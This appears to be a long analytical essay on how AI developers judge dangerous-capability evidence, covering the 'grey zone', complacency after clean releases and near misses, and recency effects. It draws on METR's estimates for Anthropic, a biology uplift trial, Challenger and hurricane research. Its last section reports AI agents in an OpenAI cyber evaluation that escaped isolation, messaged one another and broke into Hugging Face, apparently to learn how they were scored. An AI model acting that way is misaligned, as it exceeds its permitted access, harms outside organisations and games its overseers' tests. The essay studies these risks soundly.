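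The choice of baseline also affects the result, because a slow baseline makes any later acceleration look larger. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic must compare current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but Infobae reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. An analyst who hoped for a figure on either side of 2 could therefore find a defensible way to get it.

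Estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic in 2026 differ even more when they measure different things:

| Source of estimate | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Company records, second quarter | Code merged per day, against 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Staff survey, February | Own productivity with Opus 4.6 (median) | 2 |
| Staff poll, March | Own output with Mythos Preview (median) | 4 |
| Informal staff polls, October | Own productivity with the best internal model (average) | 12 |
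| Greenblatt | Labour productivity with Mythos Preview | 1.6 |
| METR, October | Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |

Anthropic itself thinks the figure for code almost certainly overstates productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies AI at least doubles a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree.

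The October polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* need not contradict METR's estimate. If researchers spend, say, half their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half twelve times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence anyway, because staff had answered with little effort.

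Another figure from September measures a share of the work rather than its speed. Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster.

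Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the details secret. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

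### Biology: a passed test and an unclear trial

In biology, researchers have run a test close to Karnofsky's "limit eval", in which a model guides amateurs through a difficult but safe laboratory task, but the result still left much open to dispute.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

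This result is less reassuring than it looks alone, because the AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing a novice's chances of success and with AI more than doubling them.

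A developer that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could accurately report that the trial found no significant difference, while one that wanted to justify them could accurately cite the four tasks out of five and note that newer models are stronger than those the participants used. The trial would probably have detected a large benefit, so it is evidence against the most alarming claims about mid-2025 models, but it provides much less evidence about later ones.

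Experts' forecasts have also been a poor guide to AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Most did not expect AI models to match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems until after 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

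The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached this milestone. Anyone who relied on the experts' timing forecasts would have used the lower figure when the higher one already applied.

The experts underestimated how soon models would pass the virology test, but the trial suggests that models this good at answering questions did not help novices very much in the laboratory. Someone who took only the first finding into account would become more alarmed than the evidence warrants, or too relaxed if they considered only the second.

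### The grey zone

Karnofsky, who helped to develop the if-then commitment and joined Anthropic in 2025, uses the term "grey zone" for the state in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. When he promoted the first scaling policies, he imagined something more like a line. Once a company crossed it, tests would make the danger clear, and governments might then act.

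Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. The company strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in this position for a long time. He also thinks that a company that paused alone while the evidence was this unclear might only seem to be raising a false alarm.

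The burden of proof matters most here. A company that moves from a rule-out standard (respond unless the evidence rules out a dangerous capability) to a rule-in standard (respond only if the evidence shows one) can change its response to every model in the grey zone without anyone revising an estimate. Karnofsky felt pressure on the people making these judgements at Anthropic, although he doesn't think the company judged unreasonably.

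Some decisions in the grey zone are still clear. A developer that believes there is a 17% chance of danger can prove neither danger nor safety, but it should respond if its action point is 5%. The grey zone causes the most trouble when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the action point, for example when one group of experts says 3% and another says 15%. The developer must then decide which group to believe, and it can easily prefer the one whose estimate doesn't require a response.

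### When judgement is the best evidence

Developers should still consider their experts' judgement. People who work with a model every day see how it fails at long, messy tasks that no automated test includes. Anthropic gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, along with an analysis of how staff used the model, and METR counted this as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. Judgement is also available at the time of release, whereas Hong and colleagues needed a summer of laboratory work, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out.

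People who distrust expert reports can also be wrong. Greenblatt, who had heavily discounted the estimates from Anthropic's staff, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is right, Anthropic's staff exaggerated the effect but were right that it was large. METR also relied on judgement. It describes its main conclusions as subjective, and its researchers disagreed about some of the evidence, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

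The stronger objection to the Opus 4.6 survey is that Anthropic's format lost most of the information in its experts' judgements. If each of the sixteen respondents had written down a percentage, the company could have compared their answers with an action point and, three months later, checked who had been right.

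## Complacency: how uneventful releases and near misses lower perceived risk

A developer that has released many models without visible harm will probably expect the next one to be safe. This is partly reasonable, because a clean record is evidence of safety. But people can also treat each uneventful release as a success, feel safer than the record justifies, and so underestimate the risk before they consider the next warning. Distinguishing complacency from sensible learning requires estimating how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

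### What twenty clean releases are worth

If every release has the same chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of 20 releases without one is (1 − p) to the power of 20. Statisticians conventionally ask how high p could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

After 20 uneventful releases, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster per release is still about 14%. A developer would need 59 uneventful releases in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

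The true chance may be far below this bound. To get a best estimate, the developer has to combine the release record with what it believed before. Suppose its 5% prior is worth about as much as having seen 20 models, one of them dangerous. If it then releases 20 more and all prove safe, its estimate should fall to one in 40, or 2.5%. The test in the earlier worked example flags dangerous models four times as often as safe ones, so a flag raises 2.5% to 9.3%. This is above the 5% action point, so the developer should respond. But if the uneventful releases have convinced its leaders that the prior is only 1%, the same flag raises their estimate to 3.9%, and they release the model. The safe releases justified lowering the estimate to 2.5%, but the further drop to 1%, which changed the decision, was complacency.

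Even the fall to 2.5% depends on the generous assumption that every dangerous model would have caused visible harm. If only one in four would have, perhaps because few attackers tried to use them, the same 20 releases should lower the estimate only to about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the models are alike, but successive AI models differ. Ten uneventful releases of models too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon are almost no evidence about an eleventh that might be strong enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX-8, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

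An organisation's record may also understate its problems. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied anomalies from two decades of NASA's unmanned flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), he found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor. A careless organisation could therefore record fewer problems than a careful one and be reassured by its record.

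### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. For example, an AI developer might discover that its filter for dangerous biology questions had been off for a month and that nobody had taken advantage of the lapse.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, but significantly different ones after a failure. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so professional experience of risky projects did not remove the effect.

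Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, participants planned daily operations in a simulation where wheels could be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across this second set of studies, people with near-miss information chose riskier options than those without it.

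Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against the explanation that participants had sensibly learned from the near misses that failure was less likely than they had thought. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other.

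Complacency may therefore not always distort the probability estimate. A company's staff could write down a reasonable 17% and still feel too safe to act on it. Psychologists disagree about what changes. Dillon's *Close encounters*, a later summary of this research, suggests that people come to see the consequences as less serious, which would lower L and raise the action point. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes the risky choices to base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often failures happen in general and too much to the details of the case in front of them. That would distort the probability itself. Asking staff for percentages would expose their complacency if Kirshner is right, but if Dillon is right, the company would also have to ask how much harm they expect.

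Near misses seem to affect experts on hazards too. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes a study of members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. In a second part, people who had previously escaped disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened.

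In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that near misses can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret the event. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second kind "vulnerable" ones. In the example of the broken filter, two employees reading the same logs might disagree, with one concluding that attackers aren't interested in the model and the other that the company was lucky for a month.

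The way a company writes up the incident could therefore influence how its staff respond. A report that describes the harm an attacker could have done during that month should make readers more cautious than one that records only that no harm occurred. But Dillon notes that researchers still need to find out what happens in a group where some people remember a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. This is a large gap, because groups make or review most of the important judgements at AI companies.

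*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an experiment in which near-losses did not change how individuals valued insurance, but did change supply and demand in a market where each person had to anticipate what others would do. Some of the effect seen elsewhere may come from people guessing how others will react. AI developers watch their rivals closely, so this could affect them even if their private estimates of risk stayed the same.

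### Lucky pilots

Outcome bias helps explain how a lucky escape becomes a precedent, since people who think a decision was good because it ended well have a reason to make it again. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study in which Martins and colleagues gave 60 pilots four descriptions of flight decisions, each with a good or a bad ending. In one, a crew continued an approach although the weather radar showed heavy rain ahead. They either landed safely or met a downdraft and had to make an emergency escape manoeuvre.

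The pilots rated a decision as better and less risky when it ended well, and said they would be more likely to make it themselves. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command were as strongly affected as those with fewer. Some of the change in perceived risk could be reasonable, since a safe landing is slight evidence that the approach was less dangerous than it looked. But the crew couldn't have known the outcome when they decided, so it should not have changed how the pilots rated the quality of the decision.

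Walmsley and Gilbey found the same bias in an earlier study of pilots. According to the British Psychological Society, they worry that pilots who fly in unwise weather without incident will increasingly discount the danger. This is plausible, but both studies asked pilots to judge written scenarios rather than observing their later flights.

Training people to notice the bias may not help much. Gilbey said in The Independent's *Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions* that his team had tried several interventions, including explaining the biases to people, with "pretty much no effect at all". This is only a remark in an interview, but it suggests AI companies should not expect to cure complacency with a lecture. Changing how they describe a particular near miss looks more promising.

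### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Investigators traced the accident to a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. The history of these rings is a well-known example of an organisation growing used to a warning.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a booster case with water and found that its joints opened slightly when they should have closed. Thiokol did not believe this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed, and in January 1978 one of them signed a memo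 warning of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas damaged the main O-ring in a booster joint to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). This was the worst damage ever found on the main ring of this type of joint in a recovered booster. NASA staff did not report it at the top-level review before the third flight. Because the worst case came so early, engineers could easily have taken later, shallower damage in these joints as a sign that the problem was under control.

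Some formal assessments became more alarming over the same period. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that they could not rely on the second ring in each joint as a backup, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. But as more flights returned with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. They never recommended that the shuttle stay grounded until the problem was solved.

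In July 1985, after engineers found that a main ring had failed in a different joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived this safety rule for six flights in a row, and the shuttle came back each time.

The physicist Richard Feynman described the resulting gap between engineers' and managers' risk estimates in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

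The 24 missions NASA had flown by then without losing a shuttle were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so the clean record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate. Feynman also objected to calling the record clean, because the damage to the rings was a sign that the boosters were not working as their designers expected, and nobody fully understood why. He compared NASA's confidence to that of someone who has survived the first shot in Russian roulette.

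#### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. Engineers at Thiokol feared the O-rings would not seal properly in such cold. One of them, Robert Ebeling, later said they were "way below our data base", meaning that no earlier flight could show how the rings would behave.

Thiokol's engineers raised this with NASA in a conference call that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at Marshall, understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz described the concerns to Marshall's director that evening, but decided not to take them to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from NASA's Johnson Space Center.

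A second call began at about 8:45 pm, with charts of the damage on earlier flights. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the joints, explained the danger of a launch in the cold. He too had accepted some of the risk before, because tests had suggested that the second ring would hold at least briefly at ignition. He told the Rogers Commission that this was his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". By "normal", he meant conditions like those of earlier flights, and he saw that those flights gave little evidence about a launch in other conditions.

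Thiokol initially advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Marshall's project managers resisted, and Thiokol's staff left the call to confer privately. The company's managers then reversed the recommendation, although its engineers still opposed the launch. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

NASA normally required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, much as a rule-out standard requires a developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. By the end of that evening's call, participants were applying something closer to a rule-in standard, under which Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, and the engineers had too little cold-weather data to do so. Twenty-four safe flights made this reversal easier to accept, because launching had come to seem normal and a delay seemed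 to need justification.

#### Was it complacency?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happened. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her argument that NASA's culture produced it through pressure to keep flying, deference to hierarchy and habits of following rules. On this reading, the managers accepted slightly more damage many times, and each step looked reasonable after the last one, so they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

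The Rogers Commission had judged the managers more harshly. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, says the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. This challenges Vaughan's reading because people who know about a danger and carry on are not misperceiving it.

The Commission's evidence supports both views. It found that neither Thiokol's management nor the booster managers at Marshall seemed to believe the damage was critical, and that the Marshall managers thought they had ample margin. This fits Vaughan's account. But somebody had considered the problem serious enough to impose a launch constraint, and engineers working on the joint grew increasingly frustrated during 1985. It may be fairest to say that the managers "should have known", which is compatible with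 their having sincerely felt safe. Complacency cannot explain the behaviour of the senior officials who approved the launch, because they knew nothing about the constraint or the six waivers.

Learning from accident reports also invites outcome bias. Commissions investigate organisations that had disasters, and rarely those that rightly accepted similar anomalies. If Challenger had survived, Mulloy's waivers might look like sensible engineering judgement today. The strongest evidence against NASA is therefore what people knew before the launch. The O-rings were behaving in a way their designers had not intended, and the forecast was far colder than anything in the data.

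### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm can be hard to distinguish from a near miss. When a hurricane turns away from an evacuated town, some residents will think they were lucky, and others will think the forecasters were wrong. If enough of them reach the second conclusion, the next evacuation may be less effective.

The evidence that this happens is mixed. Dillon describes research by Dow and Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, and the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions. But the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *The Psychology of Riding it Out* cites research on tornado warnings by Simmons and Sutter, who found that people in places with regular warnings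 often become accustomed to false alarms. Both findings could be right, since one unnecessary evacuation is a very different experience from years of warnings.

The Center for Advanced Hindsight also gives the example of Hurricane Irma. Forecasters warned for days of a Category 5 storm heading for Miami, and the authorities ordered evacuations. The winds in Miami were closer to Category 2. The warnings were still correct given what forecasters knew, but a resident who had boarded up the house and driven north might not think so.

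AI has also had a disputed false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the warning was exaggerated, and GPT-2 now looks very weak.

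This does not make the delay a mistake. OpenAI did not know in February how people would use the model, and waiting nine months did it fairly little harm, so its threshold for acting should have been low. Its precautions may also have helped prevent misuse, though the weakness of the model probably mattered more. We can only guess whether the episode made people at AI companies less willing to act on later warnings, but it did give sceptics an example to cite. Anthropic could face the same problem with the stronger biological safeguards it introduced in May 2025 if years pass without clear evidence that its models needed them.

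The hurricane research suggests that an occasional false alarm at an AI developer may do little harm, especially if the company explains why it responded. A long series of delays that never seem to prevent anything is more worrying. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing less disruptive responses when they are enough, since an unnecessary filter will annoy colleagues less than an unnecessary pause.

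### Would AI evaluators react in the same way?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who judge dangerous-capability evaluations become complacent after uneventful releases. All the evidence above comes from other fields, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI organisations have many of the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including constant rush and poor perception of risk. They recommend that organisations examine themselves critically after near misses. But they argue by analogy and focus on the systems companies use today. They reject the question of risk from hypothetical future inventions, which capability thresholds are largely meant to address.

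AI evaluators may be less complacent than shuttle managers because their job is to look for danger. Each new model is also visibly more capable than the last, which should remind them that earlier releases are a poor guide to its risks. In one important case, Anthropic became less confident over time. It wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its automated-research threshold. A company that was simply growing used to risk would probably not have written this.

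Other differences make complacency more likely. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and measure the damage to the rings. An AI developer often has no comparable evidence, because someone who gets dangerous help from a model and then fails in the laboratory may leave no trace the company can find. The developer's near misses can therefore look like ordinary successes, so nobody can interpret them as disasters that almost happened.

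Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving professional evaluators the same report on an imaginary model. Beforehand, they would tell half the evaluators that the company's last ten models had caused no known harm, and tell the rest nothing about earlier releases. Each evaluator would then estimate the probability of danger and the possible harm, and recommend a response. Researchers could compare the two groups to see whether a clean record changed the recommendation more than it should, and which of the two estimates it changed.

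## Recency: how the latest result and the latest incident dominate

People who grow complacent over many quiet months can become alarmed within days when something goes wrong. Both the complacency and the alarm may come from giving the latest evidence more weight than it warrants. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within weeks of learning that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies may have been overreacting to recent events, or responding to information that no test had provided.

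### Why order can matter

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous, and the test from the earlier worked example flags the model. The probability rises to 80%. If a second, equally good and independent test then gives a clean result, the probability returns to 50%. If the clean result comes first, the probability falls to 20%, and the flag then brings it back to 50%.

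The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992) that people often do something else. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from a current belief and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. Let S, between 0 and 1, be the strength of someone's belief that a model is dangerous. A reassuring result of strength a lowers the belief by a·S, and an alarming result of strength b raises it by b·(1−S):

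$$S \rightarrow S - aS \qquad\text{or}\qquad S \rightarrow S + b(1-S)$$

The more strongly someone believes in the danger, the more a reassuring result lowers that belief and the less another alarming one raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

Suppose S starts at 0.5, and a and b are both 0.5. An alarming result raises S to 0.75, and a reassuring one then halves it to 0.375. If the reassuring result comes first, S falls to 0.25, and the alarming result then raises it to 0.625. After seeing both results, a company that would order a pause at 0.5 would do so only if the alarming one came last.

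The gap between the two orders is always a × b, whatever the starting belief. It is 0.25 in this example, but if both results had a strength of only 0.1, it would be 0.01, too small to notice. Order also makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way, because each alarming result of strength b multiplies the remaining doubt by (1−b), and the product is the same in any order. So the model predicts recency effects mainly where the evidence is strong and mixed.

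AI developers often have mixed evidence, and their procedures may tend to put the reassuring part last. OpenAI can order a deep dive when a score passes an indicative threshold, but has less reason to order one when a score is low. In its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers. Investigating an alarming result may confirm it. But when the investigation produces reassurance, decision-makers hear that last, and on Hogarth and Einhorn's model they will give it too much weight.

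The model predicts primacy, meaning that the earliest evidence counts most, when people see a short series of simple items and give only one judgement at the end. They anchor on the first item and then adjust once for all the rest. A long series also pushes people towards primacy, because they become less sensitive to new items as they go on. With complex evidence, however, people tend to process each item as it comes, even if they are asked for a judgement only at the end, and the model predicts recency. A capability report is complex, so recency seems the more likely problem within one assessment. Over years of assessments, though, an early opinion that AI models are harmless could be hard to change.

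### How many people do this?

An early test of the model, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found significant recency effects when the evidence was inconsistent. The effects were larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts, and they persisted after training intended to help participants.

A recent experiment suggests that people vary widely around this average. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed participants four signals, one at a time, and after each asked how likely it was that one of two possible states was true. In the two main versions, each signal was correct 60% or 80% of the time. Some sequences contained three signals of one type and one of the other, and Sarnoff varied when the conflicting signal appeared.

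Only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect, but these participants' beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier. They often favoured one state when the evidence as a whole favoured the other, but corrected themselves as soon as another signal arrived.

If one or two executives make a company's final decision, the recency effect could be absent or very large, depending on how prone they are to it. The timing of the decision also matters, because people who overreact to the latest conflicting signal will judge worst just after they receive it.

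Sarnoff also found that nearly all participants became more extreme when they built up their beliefs signal by signal than when they received an equivalent starting probability and updated it once, by as much as 15 percentage points. If this applies to AI developers, staff who follow a model's results week by week may become more certain than someone who reads the same results in a summary, whether the results are worrying or reassuring. But unlike evaluators, Sarnoff's participants knew exactly how reliable each signal was.

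### Rare events, before and after they happen

Serious harm from an AI model would be rare, and people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half could press two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, and then chose one to play for real money.

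In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. The students who pressed buttons chose as if the rare loss mattered less than it should, while those who read the odds tended to give rare events too much weight.

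Much of the difference came from small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. In a small sample, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often, and many never see it. Twelve students saw the large loss less often than its true odds would suggest. All 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Recency may also have contributed. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's samples into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the student's final choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices correctly and the earlier half 59%. Someone who relies on recent experience will usually give a rare event too little weight, because it probably hasn't happened recently.

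Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's objection that students underweighted rare events because of sampling error, meaning they reasoned correctly from unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. The practical danger for an AI developer is similar either way, because its release record is also a small sample.

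After a rare event happens, people can change their behaviour sharply. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied flood insurance purchases across the United States over 18 years. The data included 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. The number of insured households in flooded communities rose by up to 9% and then steadily declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. If another flood came, the same rise and decline followed.

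This is hard to explain as sensible learning. Most communities had decades of flood records, and residents could consult detailed maps of the risk, so one more flood added very little information. Premiums did not depend on whether a home had flooded. When Gallagher simulated people who used the full 50-year record, their beliefs did not match the pattern in the insurance data. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also reports that recent floods raised purchases only temporarily.

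Purchases also rose in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much. The increase was just as large when the flooded community had a very different flood history from theirs, even though its flood was then weaker evidence of their own risk. Similarly, a dramatic breach at one AI company may alarm people at another whose systems work quite differently.

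Gallagher could not determine exactly why the effect faded. Residents may have forgotten, or they may have moved away and been replaced by newcomers who knew only the years since they arrived. Purchases returned to normal faster in places with growing populations, which fits the second explanation. An AI company that doubles its staff every year or two could lose the lesson of an incident in the same way, even if everyone who lived through it still remembers it.

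A sudden rise in concern also doesn't show whether the earlier or the later belief was wrong. Gallagher notes that researchers sometimes describe the same finding as too little preparation before a disaster, and many think too few households have flood insurance. If too few do, the people who bought it after a flood were briefly closer to the right decision.

### Changes too small to notice

Relying on recent experience can also hide a danger that grows gradually. Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on a dangerous capability and sets the threshold for a response at 80. Ten successive models score 62, 64, 66 and so on up to 80. Reviewers who ask only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last will answer no every time, even though the tenth model has reached the threshold.

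A written threshold should prevent this, because it does not change when a new model comes out. But reviewers must interpret words such as "substantial" and "plausible", and they may do so by comparing the model with what they are used to. This is more tempting when the model has saturated the tests. Arguments about marginal risk encourage the same mistake, because their baseline shifts whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

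Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed that people's categories can shift with what they have recently seen. Participants looked at a series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purplish dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them to comply. In another experiment, participants reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

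AI evaluators mostly face the opposite change, because worrying results are becoming more common. Levari and colleagues tested this direction only with dots. When they made blue dots more common, participants became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. Evaluators who react the same way will gradually stop calling a model dangerous because of results that would have alarmed them two years earlier.

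This could easily be wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, has found the opposite pattern. When targets are rare, people miss more of them and become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. If evaluators behave the same way, they should become readier to recognise danger as it becomes more common, which would also be closer to Bayes' rule when the prior rises. Also, neither experiment looks much like an evaluation. People judging dots made hundreds of quick choices, whereas evaluators have written criteria and time to compare old results.

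Research on weather gives better evidence of how quickly people get used to real conditions. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but much less if their county had already had several years of similarly unusual temperatures. Unusual cold stopped being remarkable after about five years. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

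The researchers also checked whether people had adapted to the unusual temperatures. They found that these temperatures still worsened the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, even after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. Similarly, an evaluation result that no longer causes discussion at an AI company may indicate just as much danger as it did when people discussed it.

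Moore and colleagues then applied this shifting standard to high-emissions climate projections. Temperatures in those projections rise greatly over this century, yet on average 26% of years would still be cooler than people had come to expect.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Tweets show what people find worth mentioning rather than what they believe about risk, and few of the people tweeting had to decide anything. But developers release models every few months, so if people get used to things through repeated exposure rather than the passing of years, AI developers could get used to a new level of capability much faster than people get used to new weather. Anthropic's automated-research threshold avoids part of the problem because its baseline does not move with each new model.

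### The breaches of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use tools and act over many steps. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

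METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

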